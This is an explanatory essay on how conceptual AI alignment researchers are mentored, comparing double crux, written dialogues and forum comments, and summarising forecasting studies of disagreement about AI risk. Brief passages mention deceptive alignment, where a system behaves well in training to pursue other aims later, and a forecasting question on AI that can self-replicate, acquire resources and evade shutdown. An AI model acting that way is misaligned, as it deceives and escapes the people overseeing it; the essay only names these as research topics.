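# Written dialogues and double crux in the mentoring of conceptual AI alignment research

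## Why conceptual alignment mentoring depends on conversation

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of their work is experimental. They train a model, measure how often it cheats or deceives, change the training and measure again. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and thought experiment. It addresses questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or how a proposed safety method might fail in a system more capable than any that exists. Few experiments or proofs can show a newcomer that an idea is bad, so most correction comes from conversation with more experienced people, through arguments in person, published dialogues, replies to forum posts and notes on drafts.

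Researchers draw the boundary around conceptual work in different places. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) counted clarifying ideas such as deception and power-seeking as conceptual research, as well as looking for solutions to the problems this uncovers. He counted testing those ideas by experiment and adapting existing fields such as deep learning as applied research. When a commenter asked where software experiments on entirely new foundations for AI would fall, he answered that he was classifying pieces of research, not people, so the experiments are applied and the thinking behind them is conceptual.

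Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorted research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science relies on experiments and mathematical proof. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it, with no later result to show who was right. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and his examples from alignment include early proposals for having AI systems debate each other and attempts to define agency formally. Relativity does not count as conceptual research on this definition, even though it took a great leap of thought, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith's definition is useful for discussing mentoring because it makes clear that newcomers lack a check from outside the conversation.

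### A claim that no available experiment settles

An AI system that can reflect on its own thinking might rebuild its concepts into a more efficient set, and a goal that its developers had expressed in the old concepts might then come to mean something they never intended. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Thomas Kwa, a junior researcher who spent a year on a conceptual project, listed this among the dangers of reflection. He thought that worries like this had defeated a number of alignment proposals.

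A researcher could prompt a current model to reflect at length and look for shifts in how it uses some concept. If nothing shifted, a defender of the claim would reply that the model was too weak to rebuild its concepts. If something did shift, a sceptic would reply that a stronger system might keep its concepts steady. Either result is evidence, but how much it counts for depends on an argument about how closely current models resemble future ones, which was the original difficulty. Waiting for the stronger system does not help much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI into situations where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately flawed models, and judge how much these reveal.

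A conceptual claim can later become testable. Kwa allowed that experiments might one day show what form reflection takes in practice, and Carlsmith notes that advances in AI have already made some older theoretical ideas testable, including deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. A claim is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense if it can't be tested at the time somebody has to rely on it.

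A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress, citing the very different figures they had found for how quickly certain neurotransmitters are cleared after release. That seems right about science, since someone must work out what each figure measures before anyone can interpret it. But a physiologist can test an explanation for the conflicting figures in the laboratory, while an alignment researcher has no such way to test a view about reflective superintelligence.

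Bowkis and colleagues are pessimistic about unaided human judgement on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic mistakes. They count deciding which research directions to pursue among these tasks. They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves, which the profession gave up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their main concern is AI agents that do alignment research, but they expect human researchers, who include mentors, to make such errors as well. Carlsmith also thinks the human record in conceptual fields is weak, but he adds that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even where they disagree about the big questions. If alignment is similar, a mentor can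 tell a student with some reliability that an argument is poor, but much less reliably that its conclusion is false.

### What a mentor has to pass on

The mentor's first job is to help the student see which problems are worth posing. Alignment researchers often call this part of the work deconfusion, which means making a vague or contradictory idea clear enough to pose as a definite problem. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described the aim as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he understood it, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians developed. He wrote that alignment does not yet have such concepts, and that naming the problem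 precisely would be half the work. He also conceded that outsiders would have to rely mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, to judge whether his colleagues were making progress.

Finished work is a poor guide to this kind of choice. In the comments under adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger explained why he and his colleagues had studied decision theory and self-reference, topics that look remote from safety. When they tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI, they immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, which they wanted to resolve so they could return to the sketch. adamShimi reported that he and people he mentored had concluded from the same work that nobody could contribute without very advanced mathematics, a view he had since come to think was false. A short conversation with one of the researchers might have prevented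 the mistake.

A mentor must also be able to see where a proposal will fail. Much of this skill is recognizing an old failure in a new proposal. Someone who has seen several plans fail because of shifting concepts will ask about that problem within minutes of hearing the next plan, while a newcomer may spend a month building on the flawed part. Another skill is deciding when to abandon a direction. Kwa's team, which Soares mentored, dropped one line of work after another as intractable or irrelevant, and Kwa felt that they had learned very little from this.

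All of this is tacit judgment, meaning that a person can be skilled at choosing and assessing research ideas without being able to put that skill fully into rules. Soares compares this to Michael Faraday's understanding of electromagnetism, an intuition that Faraday could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later compressed it into a few lines of mathematics that anyone with the training could use. Mentors in conceptual alignment mostly can't yet state their judgment that compactly, so students have to bring them cases and see how they assess each one.

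In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah suggests that students write down a list of research ideas and ask a mentor they respect to rate each one. Olah says this feedback is usually worse than what students would learn from carrying out an idea, but they can get orders of magnitude more of it. Carrying out a conceptual idea often doesn't clearly show whether it was good, so students in conceptual alignment have to rely more on their mentor's ratings.

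Formal peer review did little to fill the gap in 2021, when adamShimi wrote that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research. He described newcomers entering the field by beating their heads against a web forum until they understood what was going on there.

Relying on experienced people has its own drawbacks. There is usually a status gap between mentor and student, meaning a difference in reputation, seniority or control over jobs and funding. This gap can lead to deference, which is adopting or acting on another person's judgment without having checked the reasons for it. A student who drops a proposal because the mentor looked unimpressed does not learn how to judge the next one alone. The gap can also lead to self-censorship, which is holding back a question or disagreement for fear of social or career consequences. Self-censorship damages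 mentoring directly, because nobody can correct a misunderstanding that the student keeps hidden.

### The sites and organizations

LessWrong is an online forum about better reasoning that grew out of the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and hosts much discussion of alignment. In 2018, the LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum on the same database, where only vetted members can post and comment without review. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, from about 2021, working professionally on alignment is not enough to earn membership, and several existing members must first be excited about a candidate's work. The site's rules thus give members a higher status than everyone else, who can post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit work and wait for a decision.

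The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that took up alignment as a technical problem in the early 2000s. It now does research and public outreach aimed at preventing human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Soares and Bensinger worked there, and in 2021 and 2022 it published a series of dialogues with other alignment researchers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that ran about 60 workshops on reasoning techniques between 2012 and early 2020 and has since resumed them. Its staff claim in *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* that they invented double crux, and in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) they credit the center with spreading the idea among rationalists and effective altruists. In 2018 CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, also sat on MIRI's board.

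### Six formats compared

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Suppose a student wants to spend a year on a training method that the mentor thinks is hopeless. The mentor might say that the plan fails only because advanced systems will rebuild their concepts, and that they would drop the objection if they stopped believing this. That belief is the mentor's crux. If the student doesn't believe it but would give up the plan if they did, the two have found a double crux, which is a crux they share but disagree about. The procedure for finding one is also called double crux.

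A transcribed dialogue is a real exchange between two or more people, published largely as they wrote or spoke it. A staged dialogue has one author, who writes both the position and the criticism of it. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* lists many, including Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", and describes the conversation in such a piece as fictional but the subject matter as real. An author can also set out objections and reply to each without using characters, as Carlsmith does in an appendix on common arguments that experiments cannot solve alignment. Forum comments are public replies beneath a post. Comments on a draft reach the author before publication and are usually asynchronous, meaning that they are written without both people being present.

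| Format | Who speaks | Live? | Public? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double crux | Two people who disagree | Usually | Usually not | Either person |
| Transcribed dialogue | Two or more invited people | Sometimes | Yes, once they agree to publish | Any participant |
| Staged dialogue | One author, in several voices | No | Yes, once published | The author |
| Post with objections and replies | One author, who picks the objections | No | Yes, once published | The author |
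| Forum comments | The author and anyone with posting rights | Rarely | Yes | Nobody alone, though anyone can stop replying |
| Comments on a draft | The author and chosen readers | Usually not | No | The author, or any reader who stops |

The rows describe typical cases, and real exchanges often mix them. LessWrong's dialogue feature, which the site introduced in 2023 in *Announcing Dialogues*, is a good example. Participants can write at different times, or type together and see each other's words as they appear. They can publish after three or four exchanges and carry on afterwards. If one participant edits the other's text, the edit appears as a suggestion that the other may reject. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, recommended typing together because he found that people then responded more closely to each other's confusions.

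The main argument for live formats in mentoring is that a student who has misunderstood the question can say so after one sentence. With a written comment, the student may build a whole revision on the misunderstanding. Written exchanges do, however, give slower thinkers time to check a reason before accepting it.

The prospect of publication affects whether a senior person takes part. Habryka suggested asking for a dialogue that both sides could publish, because many people would not think a long private conversation worth their time. Offering to publish may therefore get a junior researcher hours of attention that a private request would not, but it also makes any confusion visible to possible employers. In the comments under the announcement, Habryka said that he would likely set aside five to ten hours for a dialogue with people who had written highly rated posts or done other things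 that had impressed him, criteria that few beginners meet.

The right to stop matters most when the mentor has much higher status than the student. Either can formally end a double crux, but the student may not feel free to walk away from someone who could later recommend them for a job, while the mentor can easily leave for another meeting. A staged dialogue has the opposite problem, because the author decides when the critic has lost and no real critic can object.

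### What kinds of evidence exist

The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned junior alignment researchers to different formats, such as weekly double crux or written comments on drafts, and compared their research a year or two later. It is unclear whether anyone has run one. The field is small, so the groups would be too. The organizers would also need experienced researchers to score the conceptual work, and nobody has been able to check those researchers' judgement.

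The available evidence is less direct. It includes the stated theory of double crux and organized tests in which people who disagree about AI risk argue under set rules. CFAR also reports that workshop participants gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came, and that their life satisfaction was 0.17 standard deviations higher after a year. These figures cover whole workshops, so they can't isolate the effect of double crux.

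Published transcripts, such as the MIRI dialogues, preserve what people wrote to each other, but they are a selected sample because both sides had to agree to publish. Participants could also edit the text beforehand. Participants' accounts cover what a transcript leaves out, including fear, boredom and objections they decided not to raise, but these accounts are influenced by hindsight and emotion. Kwa told his interviewers that he was annoyed or angry about his year and hoped he was not misrepresenting anything for emotional reasons. Eleven days later, he added that he still endorsed what he had written.

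Forums provide a large public record of who criticized whom and how the author answered, but not of the newcomers who read the replies and never posted again. Of the evidence, only laboratory studies of learning and status let researchers vary one feature of a conversation and hold the rest fixed. Those studies cover other subjects, however, and often use tasks with a known right answer, which conceptual alignment research seldom has.

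## How double crux works and where it breaks down

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux as a class for its workshops. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, set out the method in an essay that CFAR published in late 2016. He called the core idea fairly settled but said several colleagues were still experimenting with how to carry it out. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien labeled the method "Preliminary/tentative". He explained that CFAR had extended well-understood ideas of limited scope, such as a theorem about ideal reasoners and research on defensiveness, to disagreements of every kind. It had relied on informal theories about how people interact, and nobody had formally studied the result.

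Double crux is meant to save effort that people waste in ordinary arguments. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide which beliefs their position depends on most, because an opponent would attack those. They may offer many supporting points and let the opponent spend time refuting ones that never mattered. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than the other does, so two people who both want the right answer can save time by telling each other what would change their minds.

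### The procedure

The essay's main example is a dispute over claim A, that middle school students should wear uniforms. A double crux, C, might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

The pair starts by finding a real disagreement. A difference in confidence is enough, as when one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%. For practice, CFAR suggests giving everyone the same ten or fifteen open questions and having them write down their answers before any discussion. An instructor who taught the method at effective altruism conferences gave similar advice, because participants who had no time to think alone often influenced each other's beliefs and had less fruitful conversations. Thinking alone first is especially important with a mentor, since a student who hears the mentor's verdict first may never find out what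 they would have said themselves.

Next, the pair makes the disagreement specific by defining their terms and looking for a test case, preferably one about what somebody should do. For example, it is easier to discuss whether Steve should have said hello at the elevator yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. A student and mentor might replace "Is this research direction promising?" with "Should the student spend January to March on it?"

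Each person then lists their own cruxes by asking what would change their mind. If they can't say why they hold a belief, making a prediction may help. Someone who supports school uniforms but can't explain why can describe how they expect uniforms to improve a school, then work out what would cause the improvement. They can also state a claim boldly and notice whether they believe it. For example, after saying that uniforms would halve bullying, they may immediately feel that this is wrong, but that some smaller effect on open bullying seems right.

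The two compare lists and look for a shared crux. They test each candidate by imagining it settled each way and asking whether their views of A would change. If either person hesitates, they have probably missed something. If the crux passes, they look for evidence on it, or repeat the process to find a narrower crux beneath it, until they reach something they can research or test by experiment.

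Sabien counts the conversation as a success once both people accept the same if–then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not have them otherwise. He also recommends using pencil and paper. The earlier essay describes a version for three people, in which whoever is speaking least tries to work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and offers a translation. In a research group, a second student could take that role.

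CFAR distinguishes a strong version, in which both people know the method and have agreed to use it, from a weak one, in which one person tries to improve the conversation alone. In the weak version, a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound like a trap to someone who already feels attacked. The essay recommends going first by sharing one's own reasons and saying what would refute them. Both versions require people to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that well-defined questions have answers, and be curious. They also need to feel safe with each other, and a student may not feel safe with a mentor who controls their next job. Research on withheld disagreement is relevant to how often that happens.

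### What Aumann's theorem does and does not license

Double crux draws on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities for everything and update correctly on different evidence, their new probabilities for a claim must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each reasoner knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

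Sabien's modest lesson from it is that a disagreement is a sign that two people are reasoning differently or that one has information the other lacks. That is a good reason to ask questions before deciding that the other person is foolish.

The theorem gives much less support to the procedure itself. Real people start with different assumptions and make mistakes when they update. Nothing in the theorem implies that a disagreement rests on one belief, or that two people can find that belief by talking. Ideal reasoners could even reach agreement by announcing their probabilities back and forth without giving any reasons. Agreement also does not guarantee that the shared answer is right. This matters in mentoring, where a student can produce agreement at once by adopting the mentor's probability out of deference.

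### An illustration with numbers

The following example uses made-up figures to illustrate the method. A student wants to spend three months on a training method meant to give an AI system a lasting goal. Let A be the claim that this direction is worth the three months. Let C be the claim that a goal expressed in a system's present concepts will keep its meaning when the system reorganizes those concepts. Each person's probability for A depends on how likely they think C is, and on how likely they would think A if they learned that C was true or false:

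P(A) = P(C) × P(A|C) + P(not C) × P(A|not C)

The junior researcher thinks C is 80% likely, and that A is 90% likely if C is true and 20% likely if C is false. The senior researcher thinks C is 10% likely, and that A is 80% likely if C is true and 10% likely if C is false.

Junior: P(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Senior: P(A) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

The junior and the senior start 0.59 apart. Learning that C was true would raise the junior to 0.9 and the senior to 0.8, while learning that it was false would lower the junior to 0.2 and the senior to 0.1. Either way the gap shrinks to 0.10, and most of the movement comes from whoever was wrong about C.

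The pair can see that C matters before they settle it. If the senior adopted the junior's 0.8 for C and kept every other figure, the senior's probability for A would be 0.66. The disagreement about C therefore accounts for 0.49 of the original gap of 0.59, and arguing about anything else first would waste their time.

Now suppose the senior also objects that the method needs far more computing power than the student can get. The senior would then give A a probability of only 0.2 even if C were true, and the senior's overall probability for A becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11.

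| | Before C is settled | If C is true | If C is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Senior | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Senior with a second objection | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gap between the junior and that senior | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

C is now a crux only for the junior. If C turns out to be false, the two will nearly agree, but if it turns out to be true, they will be slightly further apart than when they began. The junior still has good reason to investigate C, since finding it false would save three months. But the senior should mention the computing power, or the junior may spend weeks defending C, believing that a successful defense would persuade the senior.

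### Beliefs that rest on many weak reasons

*Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017) argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people disagree. Lewis's own views on hard questions rested on many considerations on both sides, so losing one often didn't change his conclusion. He had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected that losing the bet would change his mind substantially, but Shulman might lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

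A second made-up example shows how little one refutation can achieve. A mentor starts at even odds that a project is worthwhile, but has eight independent doubts, each of which multiplies the odds against it by 1.5. Together they lower the mentor's estimate to about 4%. If the student completely refutes one doubt, the estimate rises to just under 6%. Refuting four raises it only to about 16%.

One CFAR instructor replied that many reasons can depend on a single assumption that nobody has noticed. A person may base their belief about how fast objects fall on textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science, but all of these become irrelevant if they discover that they are on the Moon. Similarly, a mentor's eight doubts might all assume the same picture of how advanced AI will arrive, and that picture would then be the crux. CFAR's essay also says that if each person has eight partial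 cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, they should say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

The only estimates of how often two people share a crux are impressions. In the comments under Sabien's handbook chapter, a participant drawing on CFAR's experience guessed that a belief has one dominant crux about a third of the time. Another calculated that, if the two sides' cruxes were independent, both people would have a dominant crux in about 10% of disagreements, and the cruxes would match in perhaps 5%. The first participant agreed that 5% sounded about right. A CFAR instructor had earlier written, after Lewis's post, that he would lean towards ceasing to investigate the technique if people could find double cruxes in only 10–25% of disagreements. The 5% estimate is below even that range, so the literal procedure did badly by his standard. According to the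 same handbook comments, CFAR came to emphasize "the spirit of double crux", in which people look for concrete claims that would change their own minds, whether or not these match their partner's.

Lewis preferred a method used by good philosophers he knew. Both people state the considerations that most influence their views, then rank them by how much changing their minds about each one would affect their conclusions and how likely a conversation is to change their minds about it. They discuss the considerations in order and move on when progress slows. This method seems better suited than double crux to a mentor with eight moderate doubts, because the student sees all the doubts and how much each one matters.

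He also proposed a check for supposed cruxes. If a person would definitely reject A without C, they can't consistently be more confident of A than of C. Someone who gives A 90% and C 60% has named a claim that supports A but that A doesn't strictly depend on. He offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes that skilled people named would fail this check.

### Cruxes that nobody can test

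In the example of the three-month project, the pair can't settle C because no existing system can reorganize its concepts in the way that worries the senior researcher. A double crux that two people can't settle may leave them as far apart as before.

CFAR's answer is to keep looking for a narrower crux. The student and mentor might ask whether the training method depends on stable concepts at all. They could check in an afternoon at a whiteboard by going through the argument for the method and marking each step that relies on stable concepts. If they find no narrower crux, they still agree on what would settle the question.

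Philosophers sometimes deal with the problem by setting aside their deepest disagreement. Lewis observed that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, know that this difference underlies many of their practical disputes. They also know that one conversation is unlikely to change either person's view of it, so they discuss a question on which one of them might change their mind.

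Sometimes the evidence exists and the pair doesn't look for it. A commenter under the handbook version described people who knew no medicine disagreeing about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They kept searching their own beliefs for a testable crux when they should have opened a textbook. The commenter blamed the write-up for saying so little about outside sources. Lewis similarly guessed that reading a book works better than discussion surprisingly often. A mentor can help by knowing what to read, as long as the two agree to stop talking while the student reads it.

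### One word for several concepts

Two people may also think they disagree about a claim when they mean different things by it. In the comments on *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding*, LessWrong's copy of the original essay, one group described using the method to discuss whether there is objective moral truth. They spent 45 minutes to an hour explaining to each other what "objective moral truth" meant, and needed about an hour and a half to reach a crux.

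Another commenter objected that the uniforms example is ambiguous. Saying that students "should" wear uniforms might mean that uniforms benefit the students or that they benefit society, and one could be true and the other false. The reply was that people will always talk this way, and that anyone using the method should get used to asking which meaning the speaker has in mind.

Sabien expects some disagreements to disappear once people define their words, and the original essay counts this as a success. He retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, whose team had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked what they meant by it, the probabilities they gave ranged from 20% to 80%. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific. That figure is only an impression, but it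 fits these reports.

Conceptual alignment researchers face a harder version of the problem. Kent's analysts could each replace the phrase with a number, but two researchers who use "goal" differently may both lack a clear concept to put in its place. Looking for a crux can show them that they are confused, but the procedure has no step for developing a better concept, so they have to do that themselves.

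### Reasons that people cannot report

Double crux assumes that people can find out why they believe things. A rationality group in Chicago tried the technique soon after the essay appeared and described the results in the same LessWrong thread. One participant disagreed with a partner about whether freezing people at death, in the hope of reviving them later, should be standard medical practice. The partner won every factual point that the participant thought the disagreement rested on, but the participant still had some doubt. In another pair, someone changed his mind about public schools and then couldn't reconstruct an argument for his new view that he found convincing.

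The method has a step for catching the first problem, in which people imagine the crux settled and look for unspoken hesitations. The Chicago group admitted that they had skipped it. They thought that writing down the main points as they went would have helped with the second problem. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter suggested treating feelings as possible cruxes, since they have causes that people can discuss. For example, a person who believes that uniforms make students feel better may be remembering how they felt at school. The pair can then ask how common that experience is.

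Double crux also works poorly when a mentor's judgment is tacit. A mentor may feel strongly that a project will fail and, when the student asks for a crux, give the first respectable reason that comes to mind. If the student answers it and the mentor is still unconvinced, the student may conclude that the mentor is being unfair. Often the mentor has only misreported the reason for the doubt, which is that they have seen many similar projects fail, and would do better to describe a few of those projects.

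Students can also invent cruxes. A commenter under the handbook version imagined a charismatic, high-status teacher presenting double crux to an eager learner who has no real crux. The two of them make one up, and the teacher counts this as a success. The defender of the technique called this plausible. He said he had tried to allow for it by checking his own cruxes with other techniques, and by noticing whether his mind changed as he had predicted when evidence came in. A mentor can use the second check with students by writing down what they say would change their minds and later comparing it with what did.

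### Whether the steps add anything

Lewis's broadest objection was that the benefits of double crux come from the attitudes it requires. He thought that people who are curious, honest and willing to change their minds would argue productively anyway, and that searching for a double crux adds nothing. A commenter on the original essay similarly suspected that the method worked mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win.

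One reply in that thread was that a crux keeps the conversation on something more specific than the main topic. It also makes it harder for either person to declare, after losing a point, that the point was never important. After Lewis's post, a CFAR instructor added that, in his experience, telling people to follow good norms of discussion didn't work, whereas asking them to look for cruxes brought them closer to those norms. He also mentioned an informal comparison at one workshop in which the group that learned double crux did noticeably better, although only that group had been told to make its disagreements concrete. Organized tests of crux-finding would be stronger evidence than that comparison or the instructors' experience.

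*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* said that the technique seemed not to have caught on as well as it should have, and had hardly spread beyond circles close to CFAR. The word "crux" may have been more useful than the procedure. One instructor thought the most valuable thing the class gave former participants was a short name for something that would change their minds. A student who has learned only the word can still interrupt a mentor to ask, "Is that a crux for you?"

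### The disagreements it suits

Dan, a CFAR instructor, listed six disagreements for which he expected double crux to be especially useful. Two are between LessWrong users, about whether to revive the site or build a new one, and whether posts should start with a note on how much effort went into them. Two are between effective altruists, about whether the movement should present itself as common sense or emphasize how unusual it is, and whether it is better to work directly on a problem or to earn money and give it away. The last two are between two founders, about whether their company should put most of its effort into improving its product, and between two housemates, about whether to have music at a dinner party.

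In all of these cases, people will act on the answer and want the outcome to be good. They can't look the answer up, so each person is one of the other's best sources of information. Probably neither began with a clear, detailed account of their own reasoning.

A student and mentor choosing a project meet these conditions well. The student is about to spend months on whichever project they choose, and the mentor may never have put the relevant judgment into words. A dispute about whether some theory of superintelligence is true fits less well, since most of Dan's cases are choices about what to do next. But researchers can often turn part of such a dispute into a choice like that. For example, a pair who can't agree on whether an AI system's goals would survive a change in its concepts can still decide whether the student should spend the first two weeks looking for a version of the training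 method that doesn't depend on the goals surviving.

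## Tests of structured disagreement about AI risk

Two people who look for a crux together may come to agree, understand each other better, or end up with more accurate beliefs. They can achieve any one of these without the other two. For example, one researcher may defer to the other without understanding their view, or both may learn to state each other's case well and still disagree as much as before.

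The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to test whether discussion would bring the forecasts of people who disagree about AI risk closer together. In both projects, the forecasts converged very little.

### Two attempts to reach agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability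 forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Some readers blamed the setup. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to learn them while considering a dozen other questions.

The second project tested that explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents show that they can fairly describe each other's views and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were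 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The work lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some did more without pay. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued mostly on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

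At the start, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, so much of the small change came from the news.

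Neither project was a controlled trial of looking for cruxes. The collaboration had no comparison group that spent the same hours reading or arguing freely. Its skeptics had already taken part in a four-month tournament, so the study selected people who were still unworried after a good deal of argument. A student new to the arguments may change their mind more readily.

### How to score a crux

The researchers used "crux" more loosely than CFAR does. They counted any question whose answer would shift a person's forecast, even if it would not reverse their conclusion, and gave more weight to answers that the person thought likely. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four. Participants estimated how likely each event was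 and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. The figures that Rosenberg and colleagues give as examples fit the standard formula from information theory:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

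H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

U is the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is the possible crux. H measures the uncertainty in a forecast. It is zero at 0% or 100% and highest at 50%.

The researchers compared each score with the value of learning whether U was true. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and C a 20% chance. If learning that C is true would lower their forecast of the catastrophe to about 6%, and learning that it is false would raise it to about 30%, then learning whether C is true is worth about 5% as much as learning whether U is true. This was typical of the study, in which the median concerned participant's best question scored 5.3% and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%.

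By the same formula, the made-up claim about stable concepts in the three-month project would score about 35% for the junior researcher and 25% for the senior. The median participants found nothing that scored close to that. One reason is that the questions covered only the years to 2030, while the disagreement was about 2100. Another is that someone's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so a skeptic at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

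A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question should shrink the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Some version of this question was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

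One pair shows how the calculation works. A skeptic with the alias Blake put catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighted by that combined chance, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The researchers score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, and they express this as about 1.2 points.

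The five percent figure is for a single question. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising events happened together, so the study can't show how much of the gap all the cruxes combined would close.

### Which questions mattered

The table gives median forecasts for five of the questions, with the concerned group's figure first and the skeptics' second. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

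| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% | Falls 5.4% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% | Falls 2.1% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% | Falls 0.6% |
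| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% | Falls 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% | Rises 10.3% |

The skeptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators reported such a finding, but they thought this very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing of the disagreement comes from the case where years pass without the finding and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. The two groups would move in the same direction by different amounts, rather than toward each other.

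Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were the five alignment researchers, including Nate Soares. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not have changed their forecasts at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so their reasons for changing their minds would matter more than the change itself. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected trusted peers to change their minds because of new evidence, but could not rule out that participants would simply defer to those peers.

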